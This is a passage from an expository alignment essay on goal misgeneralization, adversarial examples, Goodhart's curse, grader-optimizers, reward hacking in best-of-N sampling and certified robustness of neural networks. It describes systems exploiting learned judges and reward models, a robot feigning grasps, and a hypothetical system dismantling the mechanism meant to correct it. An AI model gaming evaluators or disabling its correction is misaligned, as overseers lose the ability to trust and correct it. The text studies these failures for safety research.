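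Success rates alone can mislead about which goal an agent is pursuing. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a better check for agents in similar tests. The researchers measured how well each agent did in levels where the intended goal and the suspected wrong goal call for the same behaviour, and how much reward it would have received under the wrong goal in levels where the two conflict. The agents did well on both measures, so incompetence couldn't explain their failures.

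KataGo's losses to the ring attack, by contrast, look like misjudgements in pursuit of winning. Its network gave it a high chance of winning until shortly before the capture, and only later rated the position as bad. KataGo didn't steer towards having its rings captured the way the CoinRun agent steered towards the end of the level. However, its search used the network's estimate as its criterion, and that estimate was wrong about the position.

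It is harder to tell whether the altered panda shows a failure of capability or of the objective. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader called it a pure failure of capability, since an image classifier doesn't search for anything. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. The classifier has no plans we could observe, so little evidence could decide between the two views.

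Repeated trials can help with systems whose behaviour varies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same tasks to language models at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal should appear as bias. Across all the tasks and leading models that Hägele's group tested, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of variance tended to rise with model size, though that trend was noisy. These results count against reading every failure as a sign of a different stable objective. But high bias wouldn't prove that a model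 has such an objective, since a camera with a fixed blind spot also produces the same error every time.

### Errors that reflect what a network learned

The altered panda could still be more than a blunder if the network is consistently applying something it learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with photographs. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

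E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to match after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

Furry texture might be a robust feature of cats. A faint pattern of pixels common in photographs of cats could be just as useful for prediction, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor fur over the pixel pattern.

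To find out whether such patterns exist, the researchers built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Put the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone.
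5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations only exploited random flaws in the original network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. The researchers chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every dog a "cat". Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what people see would systematically mislabel real photographs.

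| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the networks had learned something true about real photographs from alterations that people can barely see. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

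Not every adversarial input works this way. Crawford's group also made alterations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting points. Training on these altered images gave accuracies of only 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the images restored the correct label in 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label 95% of the time. The group calls these fragile cases "adversarial bugs". It estimated how common they are by checking whether a successful alteration also shifted the average output of four other networks. With pixel changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of successful alterations hardly affected the other networks. With changes of up to 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%.

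The bugs are the clearest examples of mere mistakes, since they belong to one network and a small change removes them. The other errors come from patterns that training rewarded, which gives premise 3 some support. The network learned a rule that matches the correct one on ordinary photographs but differs from it on altered ones. But a rule for recognizing cats isn't an objective under the 2019 definitions. A learned optimizer could use the same faulty rule to perceive its surroundings while pursuing the right objective.

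Later papers disagree about how much the patterns have to do with the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from ordinary classifiers and used them to train networks by four methods, three of which don't use labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks trained on non-robust features reached 31% of the accuracy of networks trained on natural images, while those trained on robust features reached 79%. Li's group regards the non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of learning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues instead that they rest on the same underlying patterns as robust features. Its evidence is that a classifier trained with only non-robust features did well above chance on images where only robust features were useful.

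Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each active concept then adds a little to the readings of others. If 50 unrelated concepts each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, and an attacker activates each by 0.2, the reading for "gibbon" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as if the image contained a gibbon. In natural images, few concepts are active at once, so the interference stays small.

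Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks on an artificial task where they could compute the true class after any change to the input. The attacks closely matched their predictions from the overlaps. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the alterations activate combinations of useful concepts. On this account, the network's knowledge of gibbons may be sound, and the error comes from the overlap between its representations of different concepts.

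### Where perception and objective run together

Perception and objective are easy to tell apart when a system has a separate part for each, but a learned optimizer may not. Suppose a robot rates plans by how clean the floor will look on its camera. It was trained in rooms without rugs, and in a room with one, it sweeps dust under the rug. The robot could be described as pursuing clean floors with poor perception, or as pursuing clean-looking floors with good perception. Both descriptions fit everything it did in training.

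The two descriptions predict different behavior if the robot can look under the rug, because a robot that pursues clean floors has a reason to look and one that pursues clean-looking floors has a reason not to. A simple robot may have no plan that involves checking its own camera, in which case neither description is clearly better. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a similar case, an agent trained to label computer code. Even if every training label is correct, the agent might learn to give either the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give, which differ on code written to deceive the engineer.

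Search can also turn a small error of perception into something that looks like a wrong aim. Christiano considers a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly off, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, and the system will pursue them competently, so the mistake becomes a malign failure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers errors in a system's world model and errors in its reward with a single theory. It proves an impossibility result for world models like the one Skalse's group proved for rewards, but no counterpart to the reassuring theorem about finite lists of policies.

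A commenter on Hubinger's definitions predicts no clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives, because performance will improve smoothly with more data, computation and model capacity. Another commenter, on *2-D Robustness*, accepts that behaviour alone doesn't separate the two without further assumptions, but points out that people can often get other evidence by briefly retraining a system or changing its instructions and seeing whether the failure goes away.

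Someone defending the argument from adversarial inputs could drop premise 3 and apply premise 2 to the learned objective. A learned objective is also a finite function produced by training, so if every such function is wrong somewhere, its scores must differ from the training objective's on some input, whatever the system does there. This avoids the problem of mistakes, but the exceptions to premise 2, such as the three-room agent, still apply. It also shows only that the scores differ somewhere. The difference could be as dangerous as objective C's when the lid jams, or it could be like objective A's and never change a choice.

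## Whether alignment has to hold on every input

Under Premise 1, robust alignment requires agreement on every possible input, so the cleaning robot that fails only under a pattern of light found in no house is pseudo-aligned. Most people would still be happy to own such a robot because they assume that nothing is looking for that pattern. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what selects the robot's inputs.

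### Where inputs come from

In ordinary use, a system receives inputs regardless of whether it would fail on them. A robot that fails on one input in a trillion and receives a million inputs a year will fail about once in a million years.

A hostile person who finds a failing input will use it at once, however rare it is. The ring attack on KataGo is an example. But attackers can use only inputs they can both find and produce. Someone who can only retouch a photograph slightly, for example, is limited to that photograph's perturbation set.

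A system's own search can also produce adversarial inputs, even without an attacker. Every plan that a learned optimizer considers is an input to its learned objective, and the optimizer carries out the plan with the highest score. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the objective overrates it. A wider search finds more overrated plans, so the optimizer can end up choosing a plan because of an error in its objective.

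### The case for agreement everywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named this effect Goodhart's curse. The name combines the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis, with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates the optimizer's curse with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. No estimate is biased, but someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten.

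Yudkowsky expects learned functions to contain many errors that a search could exploit. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange in which he told Christiano that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. These are irregular regions where inputs look typical but the function departs from what its designers intended, as with adversarial examples. He predicted that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. A powerful system would also reach them during its normal work, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random plan.

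The essay concludes that a function can judge actions correctly on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search. But it also describes an experiment that makes its author more hopeful. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers, then computed changes to images that altered the classifiers' answers. These changes were up to 30 in length, whereas two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, but random changes of the same length had no effect. So people partly shared the classifiers' remaining weak spots.

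This success is hard to extend from images to plans. As one reader of the essay pointed out, adversarial training requires engineers to specify which attacks to allow and the right answers to them. With images, they assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. Plans have no such rule, since a small change to a business plan can determine whether the business makes a profit or goes bankrupt. Asking people to judge each plan would be slow, and people may also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

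Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that engineers would train the system on the inputs its search produced, however strange, and keep doing so as those inputs changed. He acknowledged that this would not work if even a tiny share of failures were irreversible. For example, a system might dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates the pessimistic case more formally. It argues that training never fully achieves its specified objective in realistic settings, and that a gap between the proxy and the intended goal is inevitable. This makes general-purpose AI a candidate for severe failures under strong optimization. However, knowing that a gap is inevitable isn't enough to determine how large the errors are or whether a particular search will reach them.

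### Training against a learned judge

Many proposals for aligning a main system rely on a second learned system, a helper, to judge or check it. If engineers train the main system to raise the helper's score, training reinforces any behaviour the helper scores too highly. Training is a search, so it can find these errors even if the system it produces never searches for anything. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, examined this problem in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

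This has already happened with simple systems. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's ratings, have given high scores to gibberish. A robot trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't. Finding such errors can also take little compute. FAR AI reports that an adversary began to win decisively against the original KataGo after 0.3% of KataGo's own training time, and against a hardened version after 6%.

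FAR AI gave several proposals subjective ratings based on how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Role of the helper | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outputs, having learned from people's ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge outputs, for example through debates between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
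| Provides behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitates people, then consults copies of itself to do better | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Greater ability to cause failures doesn't always mean greater risk. A model that consults copies of itself has a lot of information about their weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. An audit gives the main system no direct incentive to cheat, because the result isn't used as a training signal. But if engineers keep adjusting and retraining a failed system until it passes, they are selecting for systems that pass the audit.

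Isolation can protect a system from outsiders during training, though it has some practical drawbacks. A helper has to interact with the main system to do its job, so isolation can't protect it from that system.

### The man and the holiday home

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agrees that nobody is likely to find an evaluator that scores every plan sensibly. Turner concluded in essays from 2022 that nobody should build a system that needs one. He calls such a system a *grader-optimizer*, meaning that its main or only aim is to find plans that an evaluator, or grader, scores highly. A person whose only goal in life is to find the plan with the highest possible fun rating is a grader-optimizer, but a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

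To explain the difference, Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work, or make him want to work hard. At first, both boys would behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly overrates plans that involve the teacher. As the first boy gets cleverer, he discovers this and spends more time near the gym teacher. Eventually he looks for any trick that would raise her rating. The second boy has no reason to look for tricks, because fooling his mother wouldn't count as working hard.

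Turner argues that the second boy's values don't need to hold up in every situation, and gives the example of a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the disposition. Premise 1 would count his values as a failure because of how he behaves in the house, even though those same values work properly everywhere else and lead him to avoid it.

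An agent could avoid dangerous plans in a similar way by deciding what to think about. Suppose a plan contains an argument that would persuade the agent to give it the highest possible score. Before examining the plan closely, the agent can predict that doing so would mislead it. It can then give the action "examine this plan" a score of −1, so it never gives the plan the inflated score. A grader-optimizer would instead have an incentive to examine the plan, because its goal is a high score, even an inflated one.

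The holiday home example assumes that the man knows about his problem, starts somewhere else and can choose where he goes. It answers the worry about a system's own search well, but is weaker against attackers, since someone who knew about the house might trick him into going there. It also doesn't help with flaws he hasn't noticed, although Turner points out that he at least isn't looking for ways to trigger them.

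### Whose error is it?

Turner's critics asked how the mother would raise a boy like the second. She might accidentally raise one who values difficult challenges instead of hard work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, engineers who want an agent to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for making pictures of diamonds. If it comes to value the pictures, it will search for ways to make more of them. One commenter on the essays concluded that selecting strongly among plans always requires a reliable standard, whether an evaluator or the agent's own values.

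Turner replied that values can be imperfect without being disastrous. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small influences on behaviour, and the person would still like candy if a few of them were removed. The commenter accepted this but thought the danger was that training would instil a different value rather than an incomplete version of the right one.

Another commenter argued that the conflict remains, but is now between the agent and its programmer. What the programmer sees as exploiting a mistake may be, for the agent, a clever way to get what it values. This limits the holiday home example. The man avoids the house because he disapproves of how he behaves there, whereas an agent that values pictures of diamonds has no reason to avoid making them. Foresight protects an agent's values from errors the agent would recognize, but it can't correct values that were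 wrong from the start.

Even an agent with nearly the right values may create cases that test those values during ordinary work. The first commenter imagined a diamond-making agent that finds a cheaper process which leaves some impurities, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency keeps producing borderline cases, although it has no wish to deceive itself.

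Turner also sketched a planning program for an agent that values diamonds. The program proposes five changes to its current plan, adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The same commenter asked why this wasn't a grader-optimizer, since it keeps raising an evaluator's score. Turner answered that the difference lies in which changes the program proposes. If training rewarded making diamonds, the program would propose ways to make them, whereas if training rewarded high scores, it would propose ways to fool the evaluator. Turner conceded that there was still no precise general definition of a grader-optimizer.

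Neither side's argument depended on premise 1. The commenter thought that even a grader-optimizer could be safe with an imperfect evaluator if it couldn't exploit the evaluator's errors. Engineers could also let the evaluator examine both a plan and the reasoning behind it. The two sides disagreed about which design would make dangerous errors harder to reach.

### Ten plans or a billion

A simple model shows how much the number of plans searched matters. A cleaning robot draws plans at random and carries out the one that its learned evaluator scores highest. The true values of ordinary plans follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores these plans correctly. But one plan in a million falls in an irregular region. That plan would flood the kitchen, so its true value is −10, yet the evaluator scores it 10.

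| Plans considered | Chance of including a flooding plan | Average value of the best ordinary plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 63% | 4.9 | −4.5 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 6.1 | −10 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, so premise 1 leads to the same conclusion about all four searches. But the robot that considers ten plans makes a bad choice only about once in 100,000 decisions, which could still be too often over many uses. The robot that considers a billion plans will almost certainly flood the kitchen on its first decision.

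The kind of agent Turner describes would try to recognize flooding plans before evaluating them. If it caught 99.9% of them, a search over a billion plans would still let one through on average, with a 63% chance of letting through at least one. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the agent could miss only one flooding plan in a million. Recognizing these plans in advance therefore works much better alongside a narrow search than as a filter on a very wide one.

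But considering only ten plans doesn't guarantee safety, because the risk also depends on how the plans are generated. If engineers had trained the robot's plan generator to produce plans with high scores, flooding plans might make up one in 20 of its proposals. There would then be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten proposals was a flooding plan. Most of the search for high-scoring plans would have happened during training, before the robot compared any plans.

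The errors in the model are also unusually harmful. Suppose instead that the evaluator scores each plan at its true value plus a random error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. On average, half of the highest-scoring plan's score is error. Its average true value still rises from about 1.1 with ten plans to 4.3 with a billion, so the wider search helps even though the evaluator overrates the chosen plan by more.

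Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this contrast. They considered plans whose score, the sum of true value and independent error, exceeds some threshold. If extreme errors are rare enough, as on a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the expected true value grow without limit. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the expected true value falls back to the average for all plans. The two reward models they tested appeared to have few extreme scores, which suggests the first case. They warned, however, that the proof assumes error is independent of true value, which is probably false in practice.

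The same choice arises in practice with language models. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N answers and a learned scorer selects one. A larger N gives more chances of a good answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's errors. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), experiments have commonly found that quality rises and then falls as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes other cases, in which stronger selection only improves quality, only worsens it, or first worsens and then improves it.

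Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimated where the decline sets in for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

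N = exp( (μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²) ).

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives a limit of about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the limit is about 80 trillion. A search through a billion answers would far exceed the first limit but stay well within the second. Average accuracy alone can't show whether a scorer is good enough, because its most extreme errors matter more as the search widens.

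### Which inputs count

Even a search through every possible plan doesn't require the learned and training objectives to agree on every plan. Let V(x) be the value of plan x under the training objective, and U(x) its score under the learned objective. If U is within e of V for every plan the search can reach, the chosen plan is at most 2e worse than the best one within reach. The chosen plan's value is at least its score minus e, its score is at least the best plan's score, and the best plan's score is at least that plan's value minus e.

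This condition is sufficient but still stricter than necessary. The learned objective can underrate bad plans by any amount without affecting the choice, but it must not score a much worse plan above the best one. That has to hold in each situation the system will face, because a change in the available plans can expose a new error, as when the lid of the dust bin jams.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a definition of useful alignment, but the worry behind it remains. In ordinary circumstances, it may be enough that failures are rare and not too harmful. Against an attacker, the system has to behave well on every input the attacker could find and produce. When the system itself searches for plans, no bad plan it can reach must score higher than the good ones. All these demands become harder to meet if the attacker gets better tools or the system gets a faster computer, so a system could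 stop meeting them without any change to its learned objective.

FAR AI also sets a lower standard than premise 1, despite its concern about learned judges. It would consider the problem of adversarial inputs solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. In 2023 it estimated a 20% chance of meeting even this standard before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of meeting it later, and a 35% chance of never meeting it.

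Engineers can also change how a system selects plans, rather than its objective, by limiting how hard it searches or keeping it close to plans people have already approved. *Goodhart's Curse* lists both as possible remedies but warns that a powerful search might find loopholes in the limits. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating a decision to an AI system. The cleaning robot in the table might be aligned well enough to choose among a thousand plans but not among a million.

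## Guarantees on bounded sets of inputs

A search for adversarial inputs can miss some that exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by at most a tenth of its range. They made ten attempts of 200 steps each on an image of an eight, and the network classified even the worst result as an eight. An exhaustive search found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two.

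To rule out such failures, researchers prove a property for every input in a limited set. The usual choice is the perturbation set of some input x. If no value may change by more than ε, that set is

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i }.

The property might be that the network gives every member of B(x, ε) the same label as x. Let m(x′) be the score of that label minus the highest score of any other label. The property holds if m is above zero throughout the set. A *certificate* is a checkable proof that such a property holds. Proving a positive lower bound on m over the set is enough, so the exact minimum isn't needed. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, distinguishes soundness, which means that the bound never exceeds the true minimum, from usefulness, which means that the bound isn't far below it.

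### Exact verification

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives an aircraft one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its lookup table needed more than 2 GB of memory, so engineers trained 45 networks to replace it that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores each piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

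Each network contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn a number z into max(0, z). A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Once someone fixes which case applies to every ReLU, the network becomes linear, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method can search it for a counterexample. But 300 ReLUs allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of cases. Reluplex, the group's algorithm, avoids most of them:

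1. Write the network as linear equations, treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate unknowns. Add the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property.
2. Look for values that satisfy the equations and limits, ignoring the ReLUs at first.
3. Where a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, change one of the two and repair whatever this breaks.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, consider its two cases separately.
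5. Stop if everything matches, because the values are then a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

The algorithm also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which often leaves only one possible case for a ReLU. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the case for all the others.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
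| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties): the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
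| Large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

The first row alone took about 110 hours of computation. Proofs also take longer for larger sets of inputs. Around one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same for input changes of up to 0.01, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1. These proofs cover only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

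Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs each settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### Interval bounds

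A cheaper method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs of a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wz + b, then its outputs have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU is then applied to both limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

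Take a network with two inputs, x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = h2 − h1.

The difference x1 − x2 lies in [0.3, 0.7] and the sum x1 + x2 lies in [1.3, 1.7]. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on y is the lowest h2 minus the highest h1, or 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. The upper bound is the highest h2 minus the lowest h1, or 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

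The actual value of y is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The bounds are too wide because h2 is lowest when x1 is 0.9, while h1 is highest when x1 is 1.1, and x1 can't have both values at once. In effect, the method gives an adversary more options than it has, but this makes the proof much shorter. The method certifies that y is above 0, but it can't certify that y is above 0.7, even though that is also true. A failed certification is therefore not evidence that an adversarial input exists.

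Splitting the set into pieces can close the gap. Dividing the range of x1 into four equal parts and computing the bounds for each gives y in [0.75, 1.25] every time, which proves that y is above 0.7. Another remedy is to track what the values have in common. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) does this with *zonotopes*, which represent each value as a sum of shared terms. Let x1 = 1 + 0.1a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1b, with a and b between −1 and 1. Then h1 = 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b and h2 = 1.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b. The terms in a cancel, leaving y = 1 + 0.2b, which gives the exact range. This method also has to approximate when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative.

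### Training for certificates

Interval bounds are usually very loose for networks that engineers trained without them in mind. Gowal's group therefore made them part of training. For each image, they computed the worst scores that the bounds allow, taking the lower limit for the correct label and the upper limit for every other label. They then minimized

κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst scores),

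starting with κ = 1 and ε = 0 and gradually shifting towards the second term and larger changes. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss on bad cases that a search happens to find, whereas this method lowers an upper limit on the loss in the worst case. The networks adapted to it, and their bounds became much tighter.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, Gowal's group reached a certified accuracy of 32.04%. The 2026 competition included networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of its organizers, had trained with a more recent method and describes as state of the art. Kaulen's verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image. The table gives the network with the highest certified accuracy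 in each setting. (TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.)

| Images and largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the verifier left very few images unresolved, so better proofs could raise that network's certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points. The network labels about a fifth of all test images correctly but mislabels each of them after some allowed change. The leading RobustBench network reaches 93.68% on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack, but the second figure is not proven. Training for certificates thus greatly reduces accuracy, and certified accuracy at this distance rose by only about 3 points in the eight years between the two certified results.

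### Randomized smoothing

Another method works without any analysis of the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image x, g considers copies of x with random Gaussian noise added and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + noise) = c).

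Suppose f answers "panda" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Now move x by a distance e. The share of "panda" answers falls fastest if all the other answers lie behind a flat boundary, the same shape that determined the limits on Gaussian data. Even then, the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ),

which stays above one half as long as e is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%.

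Because f can be any classifier, the method works for networks that are too large for other verifiers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is a small distance, since a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values alters each by about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

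The guarantee applies to g, not f. Engineers estimate p from a sample because nobody can compute it exactly, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the distance that can be guaranteed. If f gives the same answer on all of 10,000 noisy copies, engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.93%, which guarantees a distance of only about 3.2σ. More noise would extend that distance but make the images harder to recognize. Gaussian noise protects only against changes of limited total length. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that give guarantees for sets of other shapes.

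### The largest verified networks

Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of bound propagation with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

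These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued parameters | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

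VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and its 18 properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet verifiers left many of their properties undecided. The transformers' internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, had already removed the cases that were easy to prove.

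Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did it 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether the extra proofs are right. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while real computers round them. For now, accepting many of these results requires trusting the verifier, though the organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

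### Language models

Proofs about language models so far cover small models, parts of models or narrow kinds of change to the input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. For single layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they bounded how far the layer's output could differ from that of a simpler network used to interpret it when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. They built the set of inputs for each layer from the internal states that altered sentences produced there, so the separate proofs don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

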